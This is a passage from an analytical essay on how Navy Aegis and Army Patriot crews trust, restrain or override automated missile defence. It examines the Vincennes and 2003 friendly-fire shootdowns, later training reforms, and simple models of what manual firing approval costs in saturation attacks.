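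Kahn and colleagues also quote the 1991 manual, in which R. Stephen Howard warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. He advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply, but writes that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The passage is good evidence that the Navy taught officers to doubt this part of the system, but it gives little reason to think that doubt made them hold fire.

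The advice can make a shootdown more likely. If 10 of 1,000 approaching aircraft were hostile and never replied, and faults kept 5 percent of the other 990 silent, about 60 aircraft would fail to reply, and only one in six of those would be hostile. Like a crew that trusts every alarm on a quiet patrol, a crew that treated every silent aircraft as hostile would usually be wrong. It would be wrong less often in a war, when more of the aircraft would be hostile.

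Montgomery gives the most direct evidence of the Navy's motives. She writes that the Navy uses both its doctrine statements and the key to interrupt the Aegis sequence before firing, so that a human makes the decision. Combat systems operators gave her two reasons. The first was command responsibility, the view that a human, normally the commanding officer, should always make the decision to kill.

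The second reason was that they didn't trust Aegis to perform well enough on its own. They weren't sure how the doctrine statements would interact, and they knew that turbulent air and coastal clutter can make a radar show false contacts or miss real ones. Montgomery suspects that such errors are common enough to reduce confidence, but the Navy classifies the rate. She cites one officer as evidence of this distrust, a former air defence instructor who had run the combat systems on a destroyer. His opinion is informed, but it doesn't show how many other officers share it.

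A third motive is restraint in peacetime. Montgomery describes American destroyers sailing close to Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, where an accidental launch could look like an attack. A captain there might refuse a small risk of error that would be acceptable in a war.

A captain's reason for limiting Aegis's control affects how he would respond if circumstances changed. If he holds back because he doubts the system, a better radar or clearer rules should persuade him to use Auto-Special more often. If he believes the decision is a commander's responsibility, he would make it himself even if the machine were flawless. If he fears starting a war, he would give Aegis more control once one had begun.

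Galluch's account fits peacetime restraint best. He wanted a person in the loop as much as possible, but he had a package ready for when "World War III starts" and more missiles arrive than a watch of 10 or 12 people can handle. An officer who thought Aegis thoroughly unreliable wouldn't plan to depend on it in such an attack. But Galluch ran the training centre, so he may have been describing what the Navy wants from its captains rather than what all of them do.

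When the sailors quickly turned the key back to red, Scharre took it as a sign that they didn't trust the automation. That goes further than the evidence, because a careful crew would make a weapon safe after firing even if it had never failed.

Leaving automatic firing off in quiet waters isn't clearly disuse either. The crew gives up little as long as it can activate its tested doctrine statements in seconds. But someone still has to notice the attack first, and nobody aboard USS Stark did until a missile was on its way.

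### The Army's different policy

In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered merging the Army and Navy projects that became Patriot and Aegis, but concluded that a fully common system wasn't practical. The two systems still do much the same job, but by 2002 the Army had made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy kept people in the firing sequence.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference to the two organisations' doctrine, training and staffing. Scharre adds that Patriot operators in 2003 could choose only among a few modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier, whereas an Aegis captain approves his own rules. The officers' experience also differed. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three other Aegis ships, before he took command of one. The officer who made the decision in Patriot's first fatal friendly-fire incident of 2003 was a 22-year-old lieutenant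 fresh from training.

Hawley, who studied the Patriot incidents for the Army, told Scharre that Aegis crews also learn more from ordinary service. They operate among real ships and aircraft every day and find out how well they are doing, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens.

The two systems also faced different dangers. Montgomery points out that Patriot in 2003 was defending a limited area in an open war against a known type of threat. A destroyer may face attack from any direction, often in waters where there is no war. Ballistic missiles leave very little time for a person to decide. If the services had swapped missions, they might have swapped policies too, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from their attitudes to automation.

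### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. About seven minutes after the ship detected the plane, Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The table draws on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and, for the speeds, on the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

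| | What the data showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet at the time of firing | Descending rapidly |
| Speed | About 360 knots | 450 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Path | Inside an airline corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving to attack |

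The first official statements repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

#### The wrong identity

The fighter label probably began with a real signal from another aircraft. A sailor queried the contact with a separate IFF device, which he set to listen for replies from the range of Bandar Abbas. That setting didn't follow the contact as it moved, so he had to adjust it by hand. The device registered one Mode II reply. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, thought it plausible that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal from a military aircraft on the ground.

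The sailor announced that the contact was an F-14, and the crew entered that label into Aegis. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the operations room challenged the identification. At this stage the crew believed their equipment, but the reading belonged to a different aircraft, and the device made it easy to mistake one for the other.

#### The false descent

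The altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on details of air contacts, began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Crist wrote that his console would have shown a steady climb. The medical team that examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man convinced he faces an attack may misread evidence to the contrary.

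The Naval History and Heritage Command offers a more mechanical explanation. Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis then matched it with a track from the frigate USS Sides, adopted the frigate's track number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

The mix-up explains why the reply combined a particular speed with a descent, but stress alone doesn't. The mix-up may also explain the petty officer's repeated reports, if he called up the old number on his own console. Three other people on watch believed the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry couldn't establish whether they reached that view independently. The stress and mix-up explanations could both be true, since a crew expecting an attack would be less likely to question an answer about the wrong aircraft.

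#### Why the correct data didn't help

Rogers had no easy way to see the mistake. He was following the gunboats on the large screens in front of him, which couldn't show altitude in real time. He had a small readout that could, but he left such readouts to operators better trained to use them. He relied on his air warfare officer, who had the same readout directly in front of him but didn't check it. The officer later said the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

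Having many people involved therefore provided less protection than it might seem. Several sailors passed information from the radar to the captain, but they repeated one another's reports instead of checking them separately. Rogers had also moved his best air warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the old job. Crist thought this had removed a second check.

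USS Sides, which had an older radar, could have provided an independent assessment. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing gradually and detected no fighter radar, so he correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell Vincennes because he reasonably assumed that its Aegis system had given the crew a better picture than his.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the contact as a civilian aircraft, and they use the case to illustrate a bias against automation. Crowe's review contradicts the first point. He wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. A Mode III reply fits an airliner, but a fighter can send one too. The inquiry's evidence also doesn't show a bias against automation, since the air warfare officer trusted his colleagues and gave no sign of doubting Aegis.

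Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. Crowe thought they probably didn't decide the outcome, because the aircraft was coming straight at the ship from a military airfield, hadn't answered any warnings, and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". His view seems more convincing because that report came just as Rogers had to decide, though a crew that believed it was facing an F-14 might have fired anyway.

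#### Whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner

Scharre argues that an Aegis system firing automatically under well-written doctrine should not have fired on Flight 655, and Montgomery suggests that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on the machine. Both claims depend on what the rule covered. The invented rule against sea-skimming missiles would not have applied to an aircraft at 13,000 feet. A rule against attacking fighters would have had to cover that height, and the crew had already entered the airliner as an F-14, so Aegis could have fired before the false descent reports began. Automation would have helped more reliably by showing Rogers that the airliner was climbing.

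Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether a contact was climbing or descending, and that it separate vital information from everything else, so that commanders needn't keep looking from one display to another. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He and Crowe found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

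Hawley told Scharre that senior officers in the Aegis community are "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes. Their fear helps explain why they allow so few people to activate weapons doctrine. The Vincennes incident is a weaker argument for human judgement, because people made the worst mistakes in it.

### The Red Sea since 2023

Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone almost 30 years without a similar accident. That record ended in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. US warships had been intercepting missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement there since late 2023.

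These attacks tested whether captains activate automatic firing once they expect to need it, but the public record doesn't show what the captains did. The Navy does not appear to have released a general account of which settings its ships used, which doctrine statements were active, or how long officers left the key at green.

A successful interception doesn't show which of Aegis's four settings the crew was using. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 83 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, and Scharre saw a manual launch take less than a minute, so a crew that noticed the missile promptly could have stopped it in any setting. Interceptions of several missiles at once would be more informative, but only with a record of when Aegis opened each track and what the operators did next. Investigators had such a record for Vincennes because they recovered the ship's tapes. The inquiry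 into Gettysburg covers one ship on one night, so it can't establish what other captains did.

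## How Patriot crews moved from trusting the system to restraining it

Patriot crews have two engagement modes, semi-automatic and automatic, whereas an Aegis captain can approve a separate rule for each kind of threat. So when the US Army began to doubt Patriot in 2003, it had few precise ways of restraining the system. Units improvised a safeguard, and a Navy pilot died when an officer lifted it without realising what would follow. Within weeks of the first doubts, crews who had learned to trust Patriot without question had lost the authority to fire on their own.

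### A firing logic borrowed from Safeguard

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot gives its crew slightly more help than the older Hawk missile system did, but a person still controls each engagement. Automatic mode was a much bigger change. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the mode's firing logic from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

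Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave the go-ahead, the computer did nearly everything. This much automation was reasonable because few harmless objects fly at that height and a mistaken launch would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot monitors lower airspace, where there are many friendly and civilian aircraft and objects are much easier to confuse.

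Hawley's complaint that automatic mode gives operators few chances to intervene is mainly about this logic. Operators can stop a launch or leave automatic mode, but they have little control over how the system reaches its decision.

### Confidence after the 1991 Gulf War

During Patriot's development, some people in the Army wanted crews to use automatic mode routinely. Hawley's studies supported early guidance against this, which was in force when Patriot entered service in January 1984. Automatic mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

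The Army changed its mind about automatic mode when it began using Patriot against ballistic missiles. Starting in 1988, it upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. These engagements were too fast and complicated for a person to carry out step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. He writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" and came to rely on automatic mode more than it should have.

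Patriot's success in that war was disputed. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) quotes the MIT professor Theodore Postol, who put its interception rate at "possibly even 0%". A rate of 0% would mean the Army was relying on successes that never happened.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how this confidence shaped the crews. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem, and nobody added it to the training. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". It also cut their training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Training consisted largely of routine drills, so a crew could pass its assessments without deciding whether the system was wrong.

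Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But the Army's own board of inquiry, like him, criticized the crews' training, which it found too limited for such a lethal system.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry.

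A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The Patriot's software also looked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Its criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met the criteria, and the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft didn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, so they launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

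The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't indicate. The battery could query the aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought those codes would have made the accident less likely, though they would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

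According to the British board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. With a minute, they could have watched the track before firing. The board's figure is probably better, since it had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. Hawley mentions his figure only in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

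US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### Launchers on standby

Hawley writes that after the Tornado incident, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The table shows what then had to happen before a launcher could fire at a track that met the system's criteria.

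| Engagement mode | Launcher status | What has to happen before a missile leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | A person authorises that engagement |
| Automatic | Ready | Nothing, unless a person stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | Someone returns a launcher to ready |

Standby stopped the system from firing by itself, but that doesn't seem to be how the Tornado was lost. In the British account, the crew decided to fire because they believed the label on their screen. A second look helps only if the person has new information or a reason to doubt the label. The delay in returning a launcher to ready might still have helped, if it had given the software enough time to reclassify the Tornado.

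The evidence about the standby launchers comes mainly from Hawley, whose two accounts differ. In 2017 he wrote that the practice began after the Tornado shootdown and that commanders apparently wanted it. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he wrote that it became standard in some units after both shootdowns, and that crews wanted it. Both dates could be right, since the practice may have begun in a few units after the first shootdown and spread after the second. The disagreement about who wanted it matters more, because only the 2011 version would be evidence that the operators themselves distrusted Patriot.

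### An order to get ready

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, according to CBS News.

1. Electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level who oversaw several batteries, wanted to be prepared to fire. He ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
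3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The tactical director either didn't know this or had forgotten it.
4. The system already had a track that met its criteria, so it fired as soon as a launcher became available.
5. The interceptor, a PAC-3, destroys its target by hitting it. It switched on its own seeker to find the missile, found White's aircraft instead and killed him.

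In semi-automatic mode, the tactical director's order would have been harmless, because making a launcher ready and authorising an engagement are separate steps. On standby, a single step did both. Only a launcher setting kept the system from firing, and crews also changed that setting whenever they prepared to fire, so an officer could now launch a missile without meaning to. The officer who gave the order was also at a different command level from the crews whose batteries were in automatic mode.

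*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) analyses the Tornado case with a model in which most accidents occur because a controller's understanding of a process doesn't match the process itself. White's death fits that model well, because the tactical director thought he was taking a step before the decision to fire when he was actually removing the last obstacle to firing.

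A battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready, rather than on standby, would presumably have fired at the false track even sooner. Standby gave people time to notice the error, but they could use it only if they understood that bringing a launcher to ready would cause it to fire.

It is also unclear what Patriot had detected. Hawley's earlier accounts describe the F/A-18 as misclassified, as does NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which reports that two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, however, the track didn't correspond to any object. If Patriot had misclassified the jet, a reply from the jet's IFF transponder might have corrected the mistake. A false track has no transponder, so, like a real missile, it would not have replied, and an IFF check would have made the crew more confident in the error.

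*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that military investigators attributed the shootdown to operators at the two batteries, and that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings. NBC News reported that the investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary didn't explain how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that the crews did what they had been trained to do. He and the investigators could both be right, since a crew can break a written procedure by doing what its instructors rewarded.

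### Losing the authority to fire

After the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, the units could fire only when Air Force controllers specifically authorised it. This was a much broader restraint than standby because it applied to every shot, even when the crew was sure of its target.

Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. Bertuccelli's slides, a student's course project, give rough figures for an Iraqi Al Samoud missile. It flew for three to four minutes, and detecting the launch, identifying the missile and preparing a launcher took 50 to 100 seconds. That left 80 to 190 seconds for the crew to get permission and for the interceptor to reach its target. Approval might sometimes have come in time, but only if the controllers answered almost immediately.

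The restriction was never tested against a ballistic missile attack, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but with so few launches in the whole war, a few weeks without an accident is poor evidence that the restriction prevented one. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still kept the authority to approve Patriot's shots.

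### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, viewed Patriot more favourably than Hawley did. It judged the system's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

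Hawley focuses on the 11 times American Patriot units fired, two of which (18 percent) were at friendly aircraft. The board points out that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Both figures are correct. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of a system's shots wrong, just as most warnings from a good alarm are false when threats are rare.

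The board and Hawley also emphasise different causes. Hawley puts automation, training and the crews' unquestioning trust first. The board begins with Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. It then describes how badly Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It discusses Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training that taught crews to trust its software, after those two problems.

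The Tornado case supports the board's order, because the British inquiry concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. The F/A-18 case supports Hawley's order, at least if the missile track was false, because better IFF equipment can't get a reply when no missile is there. The board cautions that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

The board counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The board's public summary doesn't mention standby launchers or the Air Force's restriction, so it doesn't confirm Hawley's account of either. The board agrees with Hawley on the remedy, which was to give operators more control and change the software, displays and training accordingly.

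### What the Army changed

The Army replaced standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that it had the same effect as standby "but without the downside", though he doesn't say what the downside was. The obvious advantage is that operators can't easily mistake consenting to an engagement for preparing a launcher.

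An operator who always consents to the system's recommendations has little control over it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as making firing decisions through conscious thought instead of accepting whatever the system recommends. By that definition, the person who pressed the button in the Kuwait incident may not have controlled the shot.

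The Army also added people to check crews' decisions. It tried a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, modelled on the operations room of an Aegis ship, because it no longer thought two people in a van should make these decisions. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught students how to query the system about its classifications.

Deeper reform was slow. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that it had written partly to prevent friendly fire, and Hawley's team found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. The Army Research Laboratory then worked with the air defence school to demonstrate a course that used expert instructors and repeated practice on difficult cases, with positive results. Units could get the training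 equipment afterwards, but the Army did little to adopt the method. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests.

Hawley and Mares (2007) warned in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that operators would have to avoid both "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust". If instructors only tell students that Patriot makes mistakes, the students may become more hesitant without getting better at recognising those mistakes. Students also need to learn when the system tends to be wrong.

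### Whether crews now trust Patriot too little

The best evidence since 2017 is in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 being the most harmful. In the 26 rankings analysed, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0.

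Most of the soldiers ranked automation bias low because their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they were sure they wouldn't simply accept the system's firing recommendations. This is a striking change from the culture of 2003, but it is based on what soldiers say about themselves, and Drzymala and colleagues don't report testing their behaviour. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system's technical side, worried about automation bias more than the others did. The operators averaged 2.9 years of experience with Patriot, and the trainers averaged 13.

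Some of the behaviour in the interviews looks like disuse. Drzymala and colleagues mention operators who turn off or ignore alerts, but they take this as a sign that the operators don't understand which mode the system is in. They also describe operators who respond late because they can't decide what the data mean, which they blame on cluttered displays, frantic conditions and a lack of confidence. Operators might do these things because they distrust Patriot, or because they trust it completely but are confused. Excessive distrust wasn't among the eight problems on the cards, so the ranking couldn't have shown how common it was.

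One source mentions distrust directly. In *PATRIOT Missile Defense WMI C2*, part of his online portfolio, Thompson describes leading a redesign of Patriot's displays for its manufacturer, Raytheon, from 2017. He lists among his smaller projects a proposal to build trust in the system, "addressing slower decision times caused by operator skepticism". He doesn't say how much slower the decisions were, how many operators were sceptical, or how anyone established that scepticism was the cause. The portfolio advertises his own work and can't establish that Patriot crews now distrust the system, but it suggests that somebody on the project thought they might.

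Records from exercises under Weapon Safe would be much better evidence. In a simulation, instructors know which tracks are really missiles, so they could count how often crews refused or delayed a correct engagement and ask them why immediately afterwards.

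## What manual control costs when many missiles arrive together

A crew that insists on approving every shot loses little when one missile approaches, because a single decision takes only seconds. These delays matter more in a saturation attack, when more weapons arrive together than the defence can handle. Simple arithmetic shows how much they could weaken the defence, and crews in Ukraine and the Gulf have recently had to decide whether to accept that risk.

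### The time available

The time a crew has to stop a missile is roughly:

Time available = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ missile speed

Detection range is the distance at which the radar first picks up the missile. Inside the minimum intercept range, an interceptor has too little room to steer onto its target.

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it beyond that. If the minimum intercept range is 2 kilometres and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the crew has about 87 seconds to intercept it. The crew has 26 seconds if the missile flies at 1,000 metres per second.

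Montgomery argues that policies requiring human judgement rest on outdated assumptions about how much time people will have. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission to fire, and supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the crew sounds the general alarm. The timing supports her wider argument, but the story is a weaker case against manual control than it seems. At Mach 3, a missile five seconds away is about 5 kilometres from the ship and will pass the minimum intercept range in about three seconds. Automatic fire would have saved the destroyer only if the radar had tracked the missiles well before the crew reacted.

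### Waiting for permission to fire

If one person approves every shot, he must deal with the missiles one at a time. Suppose he needs 12 seconds to check each track and authorise an engagement. In 87 seconds, he can clear seven tracks. If the crew first spends 20 of those seconds changing mode, he can clear only five. A system that takes 4 seconds per track, with no delay at the start, can clear 21.

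The table shows how many missiles would get through in raids of different sizes. The decision times are invented but plausible enough to show the pattern.

| Missiles arriving together | 12 seconds per track | 12 seconds per track, after a 20-second delay | 4 seconds per track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 25 | 18 | 20 | 4 |

These figures leave out the interceptor's flight time and the equipment that guides it. Suppose each interception takes 20 seconds from launch to impact and occupies one of the ship's two guidance channels throughout. The manual crew would then stop five of ten missiles, or three after the delay, and the faster system would stop seven. Automatic control would still be better, but three missiles would get through because the ship couldn't guide enough interceptors.

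The figures also assume that every interceptor hits. If one in four misses, and guidance and flight time don't limit the number of shots, a crew that can authorise only seven shots will stop about five of the ten missiles. The faster system has time to shoot once at all ten and again at the two or three it missed, so on average fewer than one gets through.

Missiles don't have to arrive at the same moment to overwhelm a crew. Ma, Wu and Liu (2022), in *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory*, treat missiles as customers and ships as service desks. A missile gets through if it waits longer for a free interceptor unit than it takes to cross the ship's interception range. Their model is about ships' weapons, but the same mathematics can describe an officer who approves one shot at a time:

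Chance of getting through = u × e^(−(1 − u) × time available ÷ average decision time)

Here u, the share of time the officer is busy, equals the average decision time divided by the average gap between missiles. With 87 seconds available and 12-second decisions, about 1 percent of missiles get through when the average gap is 24 seconds, 19 percent when it is 15 seconds, and 53 percent when it is 13 seconds.

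When missiles arrive every 13 seconds on average, the officer works just fast enough to keep up. Some get through because they arrive at irregular intervals, and he has almost no spare time to catch up after several arrive close together. If each decision took 4 seconds, fewer than one missile in a million would get through at the same rate of attack. The formula overstates the losses when the officer is nearly always busy, because it keeps missiles in the queue after they have hit. It also assumes the attack lasts long enough for the queue to settle into a steady pattern.

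More people could also help. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, ships that shared targets let fewer missiles through than ships that each guarded one direction. Similarly, two officers who each took 12 seconds per track could clear 14 tracks without automatic fire, as long as they never chose the same missile.

### How lost capacity becomes hits

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed the standard simple model of missile combat between warships. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives what he calls the salvo equation:

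ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

Side A has A ships, which each fire α accurate missiles. Side B has B ships, which can each destroy b₃ missiles and each take b₁ hits to put out of action. ΔB is the number of side B's ships that the attack puts out of action. Hughes doesn't count ships sunk, because sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance.

The model assumes that the defenders stop every accurate missile until they run out of capacity, and that the rest hit. Hughes multiplies the defenders' capacity by a readiness factor between 0 and 1 to account for a crew that isn't fully alert or doesn't assign its weapons well. He doesn't discuss firing modes, but slow authorisation would lower the same factor.

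Suppose four ships each fire five accurate missiles at two destroyers, which can each stop ten. The destroyers stop all 20. If manual control reduces their readiness to 0.7, they lose 30 percent of their defensive capacity, so they stop only 14 missiles and six hit. If two hits put a destroyer out of action, four of those six are enough to disable both.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) lists three laws that Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares drew from this model. One is that missile exchanges come in separate pulses instead of wearing each side down continuously. A ship therefore can't carry unused capacity from one raid into the next, and a crew that copes easily on most days can still lose its ship on one bad day.

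Real defences don't fail as abruptly as the equation implies, because some missiles get through before the defenders reach their limit. Cares compared the model with 275 battles in a naval wargame. According to Hughes, the results differed from the model mostly because ships targeted the same enemy twice and hits fell unevenly. Hughes also warns that no model can predict a battle, since nobody knows the important inputs beforehand. The equation helps explain why a modest loss of capacity can suddenly matter, but it can't be used to predict how many missiles a particular crew would fail to stop.

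### Why small raids and exercises hide the cost

If the attackers in the example had fired only ten missiles, the two destroyers would have stopped them all, with or without manual control. In the table, the three ways of authorising shots do equally well against five missiles or fewer. A commander who has kept firing manual through years of small raids therefore has what looks like evidence that manual control lets no extra missiles through.

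The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave Patriot crews little experience of large attacks. Iraq fired only around 23 ballistic missiles at coalition forces, according to Modern War Institute's *Hypersonic Hype*. But on 16 May 2023, a Ukrainian Patriot unit faced 16 ballistic targets almost simultaneously, from different directions. Its brigade commander, Colonel Serhiy Yaremenko, said most of them were heading for the Patriot itself, according to Babel's *The commander of the anti-aircraft brigade*.

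Exercises can hide the disadvantage of manual control even when they include enough targets. A crew that knows an attack is coming has usually chosen its mode already, so it doesn't lose the first 20 seconds. The simulated missiles may also be easier to intercept than real ones. In hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, Dmytro, a Ukrainian Patriot operator who trained in the United States, recalls that real missiles flew faster than those in the simulator and left him far less time to decide.

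### Supervising too closely

Automatic mode doesn't guarantee the extra speed, because operators may supervise it too closely, as Hawley warns. Suppose an operator halts one automatic launch in four for a 12-second check. The average time per track rises from 4 seconds to 6, and the system clears about 14 tracks instead of 21. If he halts every launch, it clears seven, the same as under manual control.

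Hawley offers no experiment or combat case to support this warning. It still carries some weight because he has long criticised the Army for using automatic mode too freely.

The assumption that an operator always takes 12 seconds per track is also unrealistic. A crowded display might slow him down, so that he clears fewer than seven, or he might speed up by checking less. In the simulated chemical plant, participants who had been checking alarms went back to ignoring them when their other task became harder, which gives some support to the second possibility. The Army aviators who accepted more help from automation when they were busy also seem to have been saving effort. These experiments suggest what an overloaded operator might do, but neither varied the number of incoming missiles, so they don't show how many tracks it takes to overload him.

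If operators save time by approving whatever the system recommends, they will stop more missiles, but manual control will then be slower than automatic fire and hardly any safer.

Dmytro's experience suggests that ballistic missiles can put crews in this position. He told hromadske that a crew has no more than ten seconds between receiving a warning and being ready to engage, and sometimes "maybe one second to think". It took him about a year of combat shifts to feel confident. He finds combined attacks hardest, because he has to follow different types of missile from several directions, and turning the radar towards a new threat can take up to five seconds. Automatic authorisation wouldn't remove that delay. He doesn't say in the interview which engagement mode his crew used.

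Another Ukrainian unit, using the NASAMS air defence system, shot down 12 cruise missiles in two minutes during a large raid, according to Kyiv Post's summary of a report in The Times. That is one every ten seconds, close to the pace of the hypothetical manual crew. But the record isn't evidence for or against manual control, because we don't know which mode the unit used or how many people were authorising shots.

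### Manual control in Ukraine and automatic fire in the Gulf

Kyiv Post reports that some Ukrainian Patriot crews often disable automatic targeting and wait until the last possible moment to engage, because newer Russian ballistic missiles follow complicated paths that disguise their targets. This is close to distrust of one function, the system's prediction of where a missile is going. Waiting may give the crew a better prediction, but it uses up time they would need if many missiles came at once.

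Another reason to switch out of automatic mode is to save interceptors. *How Russia is taking advantage of the Iran war to pummel Ukraine* says that automatic mode uses too many missiles, and reports Colonel Ignat, a Ukrainian officer, as explaining that crews switch out of it to use Patriots more sparingly. If he is right, these crews may have good reason to avoid automatic mode even if they trust it to hit its targets.

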